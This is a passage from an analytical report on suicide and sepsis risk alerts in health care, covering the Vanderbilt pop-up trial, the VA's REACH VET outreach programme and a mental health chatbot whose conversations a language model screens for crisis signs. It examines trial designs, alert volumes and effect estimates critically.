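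None of these studies varied the number of alerts and the share of false alerts independently, so none could measure each effect separately. Clinicians are likely to distrust suicide alerts even at low volume, because they rarely see one proved right. In its silent test, the Vanderbilt model flagged 271 people for each one who attempted suicide. At that rate, a clinician who sees four flagged patients a month would go more than five years, on average, before one of them attempted suicide within the period the model covers, and might never hear about the attempt.

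### Sepsis alerts

Hospitals have used prediction alerts most often for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat quickly. Amusa and colleagues describe an outside test, published in 2021, of a commercial sepsis model that many American hospitals had installed. The model flagged 18 percent of all hospitalised patients, and most of its flags were false. Clinicians mistrusted early versions of commercial sepsis alerts. In a separate study during the COVID-19 pandemic, sepsis alerts rose 43 percent as the mix of patients changed, and staff temporarily switched the model off.

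Two Duke University hospitals used a general early-warning score meant to catch any patient who was getting worse. Nurses ignored 86 percent of the 175,357 pop-ups it generated, and some patients set off more than 100 in a day. Researchers compared about 42,000 patients from before the launch with 43,000 from after it and found no clear change in deaths or transfers to intensive care.

Later systems have done better, though not uniformly. At the University of California, San Diego, a deep-learning sepsis model called COMPOSER sent each nurse an average of 1.65 alerts a month. Nurses acknowledged nearly all the alerts promptly and usually accepted them. In-hospital deaths among patients with sepsis fell by 1.9 percentage points, or 17 percent in relative terms. The study compared outcomes before and after the launch, with only 145 days of data afterward, so other improvements at the hospital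 may account for part of the fall.

Randomised trials of warning systems for ward patients have had mixed results. In a trial of the CONCERN system, mortality was 35.6 percent lower and hospital stays were shorter. A trial of a digital early-warning score at several hospitals found no change in deaths, intensive care admissions or length of stay. COMPOSER differed from the Duke score in accuracy, the illness it targeted and the treatment that followed, as well as in alert volume, so its success may not be due to its low volume. Sepsis alerts also have an advantage over suicide alerts, because blood tests can show within hours whether the alert was right, and staff know what treatment to give.

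### The Vanderbilt trial

Walsh and colleagues had already validated Vanderbilt's suicide risk model without showing clinicians its results. They then tested two ways of presenting the results to clinicians in outpatient neurology clinics. Some neurological illnesses, such as Huntington's disease, carry a higher risk of suicide, but not all of these clinics screened every patient for suicide risk.

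From August 2022 to February 2023, the model ran whenever a patient checked in. It used diagnoses, medicines, past visits and demographic details to estimate the patient's risk of a suicide attempt in the next 30 days. If the estimate was 2 percent or more, the record system randomly assigned the visit to an interruptive or a non-interruptive alert. The interruptive alert showed the clinician a pop-up window and an icon in the patient's summary panel, and the icon stayed after the clinician dismissed the window. The non-interruptive alert showed only the icon, which opened the same window when the clinician hovered over it. Clinicians in both groups could record through the alert that they would assess the patient, either with the Columbia questions on a form built for the trial or in some other way.

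The ethics board waived patient consent because the request itself might have prompted an assessment that the clinician would otherwise have decided against.

The model flagged 596 of 7,732 visits, or 8 percent, made by 561 patients.

| | Pop-up and icon | Icon only |
|---|---|---|
| Visits | 289 | 307 |
| Clinician decided to assess suicide risk | 121 (42%) | 12 (4%) |
| Notes contain an assessment | 63 (22%) | 11 (4%) |
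| Documented share of those decisions | 52% | 92% |
| Suicidal thoughts or attempts recorded within 30 days | 0 | 0 |

Walsh and colleagues had expected clinicians to decide on an assessment in 20 percent of visits with a pop-up and 5 percent with an icon. With the pop-up, clinicians did so twice as often as expected. After adjustment for differences between clinicians, the odds ratio for the pop-up compared with the icon was 17.7 (95 percent confidence interval 6.4 to 48.8). Walsh and colleagues describe this as an 18-fold higher rate, but an odds ratio overstates a difference in rates when the outcome is common. The rate was about 11 times as high with the pop-up as with the icon.

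This is strong evidence about which design gets more clinicians to respond. The two groups had almost the same average predicted risk, and even the lower end of the interval is a large effect. The same clinicians saw both designs, so a pop-up for one patient may have reminded them to look for the icon for the next, which would have narrowed the gap between the designs.

### From the click to the conversation

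The main outcome was a click in the alert, which does not show that the clinician made an assessment. Two reviewers read the notes of every trial visit and found a documented assessment in only 63 of the 121 pop-up visits where the clinician had chosen to make one. Some clinicians may have asked the questions without recording the answers. Others may have chosen that option to close the window, or meant to ask and run out of time. The trial cannot separate these possibilities, but the drug alert study gives reason to doubt that everyone followed through. Slight and colleagues found that prescribers who gave "will monitor as recommended" as their reason for an override had done the monitoring in only 36 percent of the cases reviewed.

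In the icon group, 11 of the 12 decisions led to a documented assessment, probably because clinicians who look for the icon already intend to act on it. The rate of documented assessments is the safer basis for judging the designs. By that measure, the pop-up produced about six times as many assessments as the icon, or one extra assessment for every five or six pop-ups.

Walsh and colleagues also searched the notes of similar patients in the same clinics one year earlier, when there were no alerts, and found assessments in 64 of 832 visits, or 7.7 percent. Compared with that rate, the pop-up group's 22 percent looks like a threefold improvement, and the icon group's 4 percent looks worse than having no alert at all. The icon's poor result may come from how the trial counted assessments. All 74 documented assessments came from visits where the clinician had clicked to make one. At the previous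 year's rate, about 36 of the other 463 visits would also have included an assessment. The trial's totals may therefore leave out assessments that clinicians made without using the alert, while the earlier year's total includes them. If so, the icon did no harm and the pop-up's gain was somewhat larger than it appears. Patients were not randomly assigned to a year, so this comparison is much weaker than the one between the two designs.

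Nobody in either group had a recorded suicide attempt, episode of suicidal thoughts, psychiatric admission or related emergency visit in the 30 days after a trial visit. This does not show that the alerts worked, because both groups received alerts and had the same outcome. The average predicted risk was about 3.4 percent, which implies about 19 attempts among 561 patients. Chance cannot plausibly explain finding none, so the model must have greatly overestimated risk in these clinics, or the records missed attempts that other hospitals treated, or both. The silent test's rate of one attempt per 271 flagged people implies only about two attempts, so finding none would not be surprising. If that rate is closer to the truth, the average flagged patient's real risk was about a ninth of the model's prediction. A service that set its threshold at 2 percent because it considered that risk worth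 an assessment would then be assessing people at much lower risk.

The absence of recorded suicidal thoughts is harder to explain, since the silent test suggests that about 24 patients would have had them. However, clinicians documented an assessment in only one visit in eight, and suicidal thoughts are seldom recorded when nobody asks about them.

A trial would need about 134,000 flagged patients in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a reduction in suicide attempts. This assumes that one flagged patient in 271 attempts suicide within 30 days, and that every patient in one group receives the safety plan and phone calls that cut attempts by 17 percent in the cost-effectiveness study. The neurology clinics had 561 flagged patients in six months. Longer follow-up would reduce the number needed. So would enrolling patients at higher risk, which is one reason to run such trials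 in mental health clinics.

The trial also provides little evidence about alert fatigue, because the average clinician saw only about four pop-ups in six months. Prompting at every visit would have produced about 60 alerts a day across the clinics. The model reduced that to between four and six, half of which were icons, and the rest were divided among 71 clinicians. The clinicians in Ancker's study typically received about four reminders in a few hours. The 42 percent response may not last if a hospital lowers the threshold or extends the alert to every clinic, where some clinicians would see several a day.

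Clinicians declined to assess the patient 58 percent of the time, even though the alert popped up only four times in half a year. Fatigue with this alert is very unlikely to be the cause, although they were receiving other alerts too. A few of the 40 comments clinicians typed into the alert suggest possible reasons. Four said the alert was inappropriate for the patient, and two said the clinician had put off the assessment.

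### A larger trial in mental health clinics

Stumbo and colleagues designed a trial large enough to look for an effect on suicide attempts. It covers more than 50 behavioural health clinics at Kaiser Permanente Northwest, Henry Ford Health and HealthPartners, three American health systems. The researchers expected about 395,000 patients and over a million visits in two and a half years, and expected the Mental Health Research Network's model to flag 4 to 5 percent of patients. They planned to count fatal and non-fatal attempts within 90 and 180 days, and to check whether flagged patients received safety plans, further appointments or a contact within one or two weeks.

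The trial uses a stepped-wedge design. Every clinic begins with usual care, and groups of clinics, called waves, switch to the alerts in random order until all have them.

| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wave 1 | Usual care | Alerts | Alerts | Alerts |
| Wave 2 | Usual care | Usual care | Alerts | Alerts |
| Wave 3 | Usual care | Usual care | Usual care | Alerts |

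Researchers can compare each clinic with itself before the switch and with clinics that are still waiting. The second comparison matters because suicide attempts vary with the season and from year to year, and in a simple before-and-after study researchers would mistake these changes for an effect of the alerts. Health system leaders preferred this design because no clinic has to go without the alerts for the whole trial. Randomising clinics also avoids a problem in the Vanderbilt trial, where one clinician could see both alert designs on the same day.

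One weakness of the design is that some clinics have alerts while others do not only in periods 2 and 3, which last six to twelve months in total because the three waves start three to six months apart. After that, the researchers have to rely on a statistical model to separate the effect of the alerts from other changes over time. Chance also matters more than the number of clinics suggests. Henry Ford's four clinics serve more than 60,000 patients a year, over a third of the total for the three systems, so the order in which those four switch could sway the result.

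The protocol's summary describes the main outcome as attempts after visits at which the model flagged the patient, but its methods describe it as attempts per 1,000 visits of every kind. The choice of outcome affects what the trial can detect. Stumbo and colleagues expect an attempt after 0.6 percent of visits and calculate that they can detect a difference of 1.5 percentage points. That difference makes no sense for all visits together, because a rate of 0.6 percent cannot fall by 1.5 points.

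A drop of 1.5 percentage points could make sense for flagged patients alone. If about 6 percent of them attempted suicide, roughly the rate Kline-Simon and colleagues found at a similar threshold in Northern California, that drop would mean preventing a quarter of their attempts, a large effect for an alert. The effect would be much harder to see across all visits. If flagged patients accounted for half of all attempts, preventing a quarter of theirs would lower the overall rate from 0.6 percent to about 0.53 percent.

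All three systems already screen for suicide risk and offer safety planning, and Henry Ford has run a suicide prevention programme since 2001. So the trial measures what a flag adds to good care. If it finds no effect, alerts might still help in clinics that do less. A positive result might not transfer to clinics without staff who can offer treatment after an alert leads to a conversation.

Enrolment was due to end in July 2025, so the last 180-day follow-up would have finished around January 2026. Stumbo and colleagues do not appear to have published results by early December 2026. Little other evidence is expected soon. Walsh, the leader of the Vanderbilt trial, presents the team's next alert trial in the talk *From Publication to Pragmatic Trial* (2025), but that trial concerns blood clots in hospital patients. López-Fernández and colleagues are still developing their emergency department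 system in Catalonia.

### Sending fewer alerts

Until results from the larger trial are available, hospitals that want to introduce suicide risk alerts have to borrow methods of controlling alert volume from other kinds of alert. Alruwaili and colleagues note that tiered alerts, requiring clinicians to give a reason for overriding an alert, and software that suppresses unhelpful alerts have all proved workable at single sites. Nobody has tested any of these methods in a multi-site randomised trial with patient harm as the main outcome.

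The simplest method is to remove irrelevant alerts. In one study that Ancker and colleagues cite, pharmacists' override rate fell from 93 to 86 percent after a hospital did this with its drug alerts, but they still dismissed most of the alerts that remained.

Suppressing repeats would remove more. About a quarter of the reminders and a third of the drug alerts in the New York logs were repeats for the same patient within a year. Stopping a reminder once a clinician had overridden it would mostly remove reminders the clinician would have dismissed again, but it would also remove the 12 percent that clinicians went on to accept. For drug alerts the equivalent loss was only 0.1 percent. Losing a vaccine reminder does little damage, but a rule for suicide alerts needs an exception for patients whose risk has risen. A hospital could show a pop-up for the first flag and only the icon for later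 ones, then bring back the pop-up if the score rises or the patient reports something new. Nobody appears to have tested such a rule.

Tiered systems reserve interruptions for the most important alerts. The hospitals that Slight and colleagues studied used three tiers. At the top level, the prescriber had to stop one of the drugs before continuing. At the middle level, the prescriber had to choose a reason to override the warning, and at the lowest level the warning did not interrupt. Tiers only help if few alerts reach the upper levels. Pharmacists in the psychiatric hospitals described in *User Perspectives on Barriers and Facilitators* also worked with a tiered system, and one said there were still so many alerts that colleagues were just clicking "bypass, bypass". Some nurses there had switched off their notifications of new orders.

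A suicide model with two alert tiers might show a pop-up for scores above a high threshold and an icon for scores above a lower one. The Vanderbilt trial suggests that a hospital adding the icon tier as a precaution would get few extra assessments and more unanswered alerts on record.

Requiring clinicians to give a reason for overriding an alert is meant to make them think and to give managers data for improving the system, but it does both poorly when clinicians answer by reflex. In Slight and colleagues' sample, prescribers chose "other" for 98 overrides and wrote an explanation for only 18 of them. A reason that commits the clinician to a later action, such as "will assess at next visit", is useful only if the software checks whether the action was taken and reminds someone if it wasn't.

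The timing of alerts is also easy to change. Newton and colleagues found that doctors quickly dismissed alerts that appeared as they opened a patient's chart, because they had opened it for another purpose. An alert about suicide risk might get more attention when the clinician is already asking about mood or reviewing medicines, but the Vanderbilt trial did not test this because it compared only the form of the alert.

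Another approach is for the software to put high-risk patients on a worklist, ranked by score, instead of interrupting busy clinicians with alerts. A designated person then works through the list. Amusa and colleagues describe Sepsis Watch, a Duke University programme in which rapid response nurses monitor a dashboard of patients at high risk of sepsis. After its launch, the hospital doubled its rate of completing the recommended care within three hours. There was no control group, and the hospital had also redesigned staff roles and trained people for the programme, so the dashboard may account for only part of the improvement.

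Staff capacity still limits worklists. Case managers at one hospital discussed patients whom a model had listed as at high risk of readmission, but could offer help to only about a quarter of them because they lacked resources and a clear course of action. Staff can also easily leave a list until the next day, so it is a poor way to handle someone in immediate danger. A list suits a statistical risk that builds over weeks, if someone has the time and the duty to work through it.

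## The US veterans' suicide outreach programme

REACH VET is a worklist of this kind that covers a whole health system. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) began sending it to all its facilities in early 2017, and researchers have since counted how many people attempted suicide or died after being listed.

### From the list to the phone call

VA built the model partly because questionnaires miss many people. *Clinically Based Suicide Prevention*, a set of slides by McCarthy, one of the model's developers, reports that 72 percent of suicides occurred among patients who had screened negative on item 9 of the PHQ-9. The model is a logistic regression with 61 inputs from the health record, including past attempts, psychiatric diagnoses, certain medicines, recent emergency visits and marital status. An earlier version had 381. Government Executive's *Inside VA's yearslong AI effort to uncover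 veterans at high risk* (2025) quotes Ronald Kessler, the Harvard researcher who helped shorten the model, as saying that accuracy rises with more inputs, then levels off and eventually falls.

*Veteran Suicide* (2022), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, describes what happens next. At each facility, a coordinator has a week to open the month's list on a dashboard, choose a clinician for each veteran and notify that clinician. This is the veteran's mental health clinician if they have one, and otherwise usually someone in primary care. The clinician then has another week to check the record for gaps, such as missed appointments or a specialist the veteran has never seen, and to contact the veteran, explain the flag and discuss more care. The conversation has no script, and the clinician and the veteran decide together what to add. The coordinator and the clinician each write a note in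 the record.

VA handles people in immediate danger separately, through its crisis line and a screening programme that asks patients the Columbia questions at least once a year.

### A list of fixed length

Each facility's list holds the top 0.1 percent of its recent patients, so its length depends on the size of the facility and not on how many patients are in danger. In June 2021 the lists at the seven facilities the auditors sampled had between 16 and 46 names.

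The programme creates less new work than the number of flags implies. Between February 2017 and June 2021 the model produced 351,234 flags for 98,814 veterans, so 72 percent were repeats. In an average month it flagged about 6,600 veterans, but only about 1,900 for the first time, or 13 per facility. It flagged more than 1,400 veterans over 20 times each. When a veteran is flagged again, the clinician decides whether another call is worthwhile.

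Flagging a fixed share of patients caps the workload, but it also means the list does not get longer if risk rises everywhere. The cut-off score also differs between facilities, so a veteran just below it at a hospital with many high-risk patients might have made the list at another.

The model uses only the records of people who have used VA health care in the past two years, so it cannot flag many veterans. In 2020, those records covered 5.9 million veterans, while 13.4 million had received no recent VA care, according to the National Academies' *Identifying and Managing Veteran Suicide Risk* (2023). GAO notes that about three in five of the veterans who died by suicide in 2019 had not used VA health care that year or the year before.

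The list also misses nearly all the suicides among VA's own patients. In *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration’s REACH VET suicide prediction*, Harris, Finlay and Meerwijk (2025) ran the original model on records from five months of 2018.

| Average month in 2018 | All VA patients | On the list | Share of events on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 6,277,109 | 6,276 | |
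| Suicide deaths within 30 days | 179 | 3.4 | 1.9% |
| Suicide attempts or deaths within 30 days | 2,236 | 325 | 14.5% |

About one listed veteran in 1,850 died by suicide within the month. Even a perfect model would have had a predictive value of only 2.8 percent, because there were 179 suicides and 6,276 names on the list. But a perfect model would have listed all 179, while the actual model missed 98 percent of them because it ranked them too low. A better model or a longer list could reduce the number missed.

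The list looks much better for attempts. About 5 percent of the people on it attempted suicide or died within 30 days, well above the 0.8 percent at which Ross and colleagues estimated that a safety plan and follow-up calls would be worth paying for.

Kessler thinks VA could identify more of the veterans who die by suicide for the same money. He told Government Executive that a different model, applied only to veterans who had recently been in hospital, would identify three times as many.

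### Do clinicians already know these people?

GAO found that 76 percent of the veterans on the list had no "high risk for suicide" flag in their record beforehand. VA clinicians set that flag, so the model picks out people they had not marked as being in danger. Flags were even rarer further down the ranking. Fewer than 2 percent of patients in the model's top 5 percent had clinical flags, according to a grant summary at UAMS, a medical university in Arkansas.

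However, officials at all seven sampled facilities told the auditors that most of the listed veterans were already in care and known to staff. VA's internal evaluations found that the model may mostly identify people who already receive VA's most intensive mental health care. A veteran can see a therapist every week without having a high-risk flag, but existing care limits what an outreach call can add. One official thought the list helped most with patients such as those newly diagnosed with cancer, who were often in hospital but had no contact with mental health staff. VA has proposed a pilot that would combine the risk score with signs that a patient is disengaging from treatment.

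### Subtracting what would have happened anyway

Many listed veterans would have improved without a call. McCarthy and colleagues allowed for this with a triple-difference design, which has three steps:

1. For each veteran, they compared the six months after joining the list with the six months before.
2. They subtracted the same change among veterans ranked just below the cut-off, between the top 0.1 and 0.3 percent, who got no outreach. This removes anything that affected all high-risk patients at the time.
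3. They ran the model on records from March 2014 to December 2015 to find who would have been on the list had it existed, repeated the first two steps, and subtracted the result. This removes the extra improvement that people in the very top tier show without any programme.

The table shows the calculation for suicide attempts. Each figure is the percentage-point change in the share of veterans with a documented attempt.

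| | Top 0.1% | Just below the cut-off | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| REACH VET, 2017–18 | −10 | −4 | −6 |
| Before REACH VET, 2014–15 | −7 | −3 | −4 |
| Triple difference | | | −2 |

The top tier had fallen by 7 points in 2014 and 2015, when there was no list, so treating the whole 10-point fall as the programme's effect, as in a simple before-and-after study, would have overstated it.

VA and others usually quote a 5 percent reduction in attempts, which comes from the analysis adjusted for age and sex. McCarthy and colleagues calculated absolute differences, so this means 5 percentage points, or 5 fewer veterans with a documented attempt for every 100 on the list, rather than a relative fall of one-twentieth. That is a large effect, two and a half times the unadjusted reduction of 2 points. The groups' average ages were within about three years of each other and their shares of men within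 1.5 points, so adjustment should have changed little. Some of the difference between the two estimates probably comes from the statistical model, and 2 points is the safer figure. Even that would mean about 800 fewer people with a documented attempt among the 40,816 who joined the list in 2017 and 2018.

The other adjusted results are for the six months after a veteran joined the list.

| Outcome | Estimated effect per 100 listed veterans |
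|---|---|
| Completed outpatient appointments | 31 more |
| Psychiatric admissions | 8 fewer |
| Days with an emergency department visit | 3 fewer |
| New safety plan, among those without one in the past two years | 8 more (4 before adjustment) |
| Outpatient mental health visits | No clear change |

Veterans also missed a slightly smaller share of their appointments. Of the listed veterans who had no recent safety plan, 16.8 percent received one within six months, compared with 12.8 percent before the programme, so five in six still had none. McCarthy and colleagues could not test which part of the programme produced the other gains.

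### No detectable effect on deaths

In the same evaluation, 84 of 30,288 listed veterans died by suicide within six months (0.28 percent), compared with 92 of 36,602 in the earlier period (0.25 percent). The difference could easily be due to chance. McCarthy and colleagues had death records for about 150,000 people and calculated that they would have needed more than 430,000 to detect a 10 percent reduction.

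*The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk* (Dent, Cooper and McCarthy, 2025) repeated the analysis with 266,246 observations and up to two years of follow-up. A hazard ratio below 1 would mean fewer deaths than expected without the programme. For suicide, the ratio was 1.18 at six months, 1.25 at a year and 0.92 at two years, and all three confidence intervals included 1. The one-year interval (0.94 to 1.67) suggests that any benefit in the first year was small, but the two-year interval (0.68 to 1.24) is compatible with anything from a reduction of about a third to an increase of about a quarter. Deaths from accidents and other external causes did not change, nor did deaths from all causes. Detecting a 10 percent difference over a year would take about 1.4 million patients, and VA adds only about 22,000 new people to the list each year, so a study of that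 size is many years away.

David Shulkin, who led VA when the programme began, told Government Executive that research had shown it was saving veterans' lives, but the published evaluations do not support that.

Outreach could reduce attempts without reducing deaths if it works only for some kinds of patient. Dent and colleagues point out that people who die by suicide are more often older and male, and tend to use more lethal methods, than people who survive an attempt. They suggest that the programme may be less effective for these groups. Harris and colleagues' figures suggest that the kind of patient the list selects may be another reason. Deaths made up about one in 95 suicide attempts and deaths among listed veterans, compared with about one in 11 among all other VA patients. The model was built to predict deaths, but nearly all the attempts among the veterans it lists were non-fatal.

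### What could bias the comparison

VA did not assign veterans to the programme at random, and the two periods are three years apart. In 2018, during the second period, VA introduced standard suicide screening for all its patients. The lower-ranked veterans were screened too, so comparing the two groups should remove most of the screening's effect, but some would remain if clinicians followed up more thoroughly with the highest-ranked patients.

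McCarthy and colleagues checked whether the groups' outcomes were already changing differently before anyone joined the list. For everything except appointments, small differences remained after the triple-difference adjustment. They consider these close to zero, but the estimated effect on attempts is itself only a few points. The comparison group also excludes anyone who rose into the top tier in the following six months, so it consists of people whose risk did not get much worse. This matters less if the exclusion worked the same way in both periods.

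The analysis of deaths is weaker in one respect. Patients had to be alive to join the list, so there were no deaths in the previous six months to compare with later ones, and the researchers could take only two differences.

Records of attempts depend partly on reports from local staff, which may be incomplete. According to McCarthy's slides, these reports identify only about one in three suicides among VA patients. The evaluations took deaths from national death certificates, but no similar register exists for attempts. Closer attention to listed veterans would probably lead staff to record more of their attempts. In that case, as McCarthy and colleagues argue, the true reduction would be larger than the estimate.

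VA employees carried out both evaluations, and John McCarthy helped develop the model. Neither paper found a reduction in deaths, which is some reassurance that they did not report only favourable results.

### From a third of veterans reached to nearly nine in ten

The main evaluation counted everyone on the list, whether or not anyone had called them, and it covered the period when delivery was weakest.

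| Share of listed veterans | March 2017 | December 2018 | September 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator acknowledged the name | 87% | 98% | 100% |
| Clinician acknowledged the name | 51% | 91% | 99% |
| Clinician reviewed the veteran's care | 46% | 88% | 99% |
| Staff attempted outreach | 43% | 86% | 99% |
| Staff reached the veteran | 32% | 61% | About 88% |

The first four rows come from McCarthy, and the last combines them with his figures for the share of outreach attempts that succeeded. That share was 74 percent, fell to 71 percent in 2018, and then rose to 89 percent. The fall is not surprising, because staff were by then trying to reach twice as many people, some of whom were presumably harder to find.

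VA officials told GAO that in June 2022 staff had reviewed care and attempted outreach for 99 percent of listed veterans. Clinicians need not repeat the call when a name reappears, so the figure presumably includes earlier calls to people who stayed on the list. It also comes from notes that staff enter on a template, and it does not measure the quality of the review or the conversation. Some coordinators told Government Executive that large caseloads and small teams made it hard to keep trying to reach veterans who did not respond.

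The effect on attempts could therefore be larger now than in 2017 and 2018, but nobody has published an estimate for later years. Poor delivery is a weaker explanation for the lack of a detected effect on deaths, because Dent and colleagues included veterans who joined the list up to June 2021.

### The dispute over women

In 2024, The Fuller Project's *Artificial Intelligence* reported that the model raised the scores of veterans who were "divorced and male" or "widowed and male" but not those of any group of women. The model also left out military sexual trauma and intimate partner violence, which are both linked to suicide among women veterans. About one in three women and one in 50 men tell a VA clinician that they have experienced military sexual trauma. The suicide rate among women veterans had just risen by 24 percent in a year, four times the increase among men.

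Matthew Miller, VA's director of suicide prevention, replied that VA had considered sexual trauma among hundreds of variables and found it was not one of the strongest predictors. A VA official told Government Executive (*VA is updating its AI suicide risk model to reach more women*, 2024) that the model prioritised whoever was at highest risk, and acknowledged that being male raised the score. Naomi Mathis of Disabled American Veterans, a charity that had raised the problem months earlier, objected that many victims never report the trauma, and that leaving it out of the model ignored those who did.

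Men's suicide rate is higher, so a higher score for men is not in itself an error. Women made up 7 percent of listed veterans in 2017 and 2018, and they are roughly 9 percent of VA patients by The Fuller Project's figures. The evidence on sexual trauma also covers men. I.M. Matters (2025), a physicians' magazine, describes a study of more than 5 million VA patients aged 50 or over. The estimated share who had attempted suicide by age 90 was about three times as high among patients with a history of military sexual trauma as among those without one, at 19 versus 6 percent for men and 9 versus 3 percent for women. More men than women in the study had screened positive for such trauma because VA has so many more male patients.

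Miller's explanation could still be right. A variable linked to triple the risk can add little to a model that already includes the depression and emergency visits that often follow the trauma. The question is whether the list catches as large a share of women's suicide attempts as of men's. VA said it had tested the model for fairness, but it declined to give The Fuller Project data on the veterans it had flagged. A test based on deaths would be of little use, because at the average rate the 2,852 women who joined the list in 2017 and 2018 would have had about eight suicides among them in six months.

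### The rebuilt model

VA replaced the model with REACH VET 2.0 in June 2025. The new version adds military sexual trauma and intimate partner violence as inputs and drops race and ethnicity, according to *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk* (2025). The list still covers a fixed share of patients, so each woman added because of the new inputs displaces another patient.

*Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients*, a summary from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, says that the developers used the records of more than 7 million veterans from 2016 to 2019 and 650 predictors, more than ten times as many as before. They combined several kinds of model, which can use more inputs than the single regression that Kessler shortened. The summary reports that 2.0 identifies more cases, concentrates risk better in the top tier and performs equitably across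 demographic groups, but it gives no figures to compare with the old list's 1.9 percent of suicides. For most of the period the data cover, staff were already calling people on the original list. If those calls prevented some attempts, the new model may underestimate the risk of similar patients.

In November 2025, Congress passed a funding law for fiscal 2026 that encourages VA to use predictive modelling for suicide prevention and gives it $698 million for suicide prevention as a whole. At a hearing in September 2025, VA's chief technology officer told members that REACH VET had identified more than 130,000 veterans and was reducing suicide attempts. The claim about suicide attempts rests on the evaluation of 2017 and 2018, and VA does not appear to have published outcomes for veterans flagged by the new model by early December 2026.

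VA's 2026 annual report showed that suicide rates fell among veterans enrolled in its health care and rose among those who were not, according to FOX 5 DC's *VA releases annual veteran suicide prevention report, prevention remains top clinical priority* (2026). REACH VET can account for very little of that difference. Even if it had prevented every suicide within 30 days among the people on its list in an average month of 2018, about 176 VA patients would have died by suicide instead of 179.

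## Mental health apps and chatbots with clinicians on call

VA clinicians have up to two weeks to call veterans who are already patients, whereas staff at a mental health app have a phone number for someone they have never met, who may have typed something alarming a few minutes ago. The October 2026 study of the Sona chatbot by Glasner and colleagues, who work for Digital Therapeutics, the company behind the app, is the fullest account of what happens after such a message.

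### Two triggers and one channel

The company recruited American adults through Prolific and CloudResearch, websites where people sign up for studies. In the app, 624 people answered the PHQ-9 in phase 1 (April 2026) and 650 in phase 2 (July). For phase 2, the researchers accepted only people with at least mild symptoms of depression or anxiety, because they wanted enough conversations about suicide to test their software.

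In both phases, any answer above "not at all" to item 9 of the questionnaire raised an alert. Phase 2 added Claude Opus 4.7, the language model that screens finished conversations. Its alerts went to the same Slack channel as the questionnaire alerts. Both kinds were claimed with an emoji and triggered repeated prompts until a clinician recorded an outcome.

Only the chatbot could respond during a conversation. Its instructions were to answer direct disclosures and to ask a direct safety question when several indirect signs appeared together, such as giving away possessions and becoming suddenly calm after a depression.

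### Forty-four alerts per 100 users

Over 30 days, the 650 people in phase 2 produced 284 alerts, 234 from the questionnaire and 50 from conversations. That is about 44 alerts from 26 people per 100 users. Of those 26, staff reached 11, administered the ASQ to 8 and completed a safety plan with 2.

Nearly half of the alerts came from the questionnaire people filled in on joining, on which 133 of the 650 gave a positive answer. An app that gains thousands of users after an advertising campaign would therefore get a surge of alerts within days. Ten thousand new users like those in phase 2 would trigger about 4,400 alerts in a month. A general user base would probably trigger fewer. In phase 1, which had no symptom requirement, 13 in 100 people triggered an alert on joining, compared with 20 in 100 in phase 2.

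Many of these alerts did not lead to an urgent conversation. Clinicians completed 71 ASQ assessments with 53 people in phase 2. In 30 of them, the person answered no to every question, and another 40 were non-acute positives. Some who answered no may have been unwilling to tell a stranger on the phone what they had told an app. At least 44 of the 73 people whom staff reached were already receiving mental health care.

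Glasner and colleagues suggest that the app itself could instead ask the ASQ questions when someone joins. Clinicians would then phone acute positives at once, while non-acute positives would get safety planning materials and, where possible, a link to their existing therapist. This would remove most of the calls, but it would depend on people honestly typing yes when asked if they are thinking of killing themselves right now. Nobody has yet evaluated this approach in a chatbot.

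### Quick to call, slow to reach

Clinicians in phase 2 began outreach a mean of 11.5 minutes after the alert, and the longest recorded delay was 58 minutes. They reached 73 of the 172 people who triggered an alert (42.4 percent).

The average response time is less certain than it looks because Glasner and colleagues could calculate response times for only 91 of the 284 alerts. The repeated prompts got clinicians to document an outcome for every alert, but evidently not always a usable time. If clinicians were less likely to record a usable time when they responded slowly, the true average is longer. The phase 1 mean of 11.2 minutes is more reliable because it covers all 81 alerts in that phase.

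The contact rate rose from 31 percent of people in phase 1 to 42 percent in phase 2, when the team began sending text messages as well as calling. Of the 98 successful contacts, 58 were by phone, 28 by text and 5 by email, and the method was unspecified for 7. But some people in phase 2 triggered several alerts, which gave staff several chances to reach them. The rate per alert rose only from 31 to 35 percent, so texting may have helped less than it appears from the per-person rates.

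Of the 99 people whom staff never reached, 55 talked to Sona again after the day of their first alert, with a median of five further conversations. The company was in regular contact with these people through the chatbot while its clinicians were failing to reach them by phone. Glasner and colleagues mention prompts or screening questions inside the chat as a next step, which seems the obvious one.

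Calls may also have gone unanswered because people did not expect them. The researchers interviewed seven participants who had triggered alerts and answered the call. The participants appreciated that a person had called, but several were surprised, including some who remembered reading that it might happen. One disliked having to give emergency contact numbers to a caller "out of the blue". Others asked for a separate page at sign-up explaining that staff might phone, and for an estimate of how soon. People who ignored a call from an unknown number might have had stronger views.

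### The one acute positive

Only one of the 71 assessments was acute positive. This person had triggered an alert on joining, but staff could not reach them by phone, email or text. Thirty days later, the follow-up questionnaire triggered a second alert. The person again did not answer the phone but replied to text messages and, in answering the ASQ questions, reported current suicidal thoughts and concrete plans.

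The person declined both the fuller assessment and a safety plan. The clinician sent crisis resources, tried the emergency contact and got no answer, then asked the county's mental health crisis service for a welfare check. The county worked with local police, who met the person face to face. The person denied any suicidal intent, received information about local services and did not go to hospital. The county service followed up later.

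For the month after the first alert, Sona's protocol had put this person in the same category as everyone else who did not pick up. Nobody knows whether the danger was already present then, but the case makes it hard to assume that the people staff could not reach were safer than the people they could. If acute risk were as common among the 99 unreached people as among the 53 who completed an assessment, there would have been about two more such cases. Because that estimate is based on a single case, the real number could as easily be none or seven.

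### A test without the hard cases

Glasner and colleagues tested the software that reads conversations on CRADLE-Dialogue, a public set of test conversations. The software flagged all 58 conversations that contained current, active suicidal thoughts (100 percent sensitivity) and wrongly flagged 2 of 309 in the comparison group (99.4 percent specificity).

The set comes from Byun, Lott and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Level Crisis Detection in Mental Health Conversations*. They had GPT-5 turn 600 Reddit posts into conversations averaging 15 turns, set in places such as a therapy session, a doctor's surgery or an online forum. None takes place with a chatbot. Four mental health professionals then labelled the turns. They marked the first ambiguous hint of a crisis and, separately, the point where a particular kind of crisis became explicit. (The dataset calls the first label an "Alert", although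 it has nothing to do with messages to staff.)

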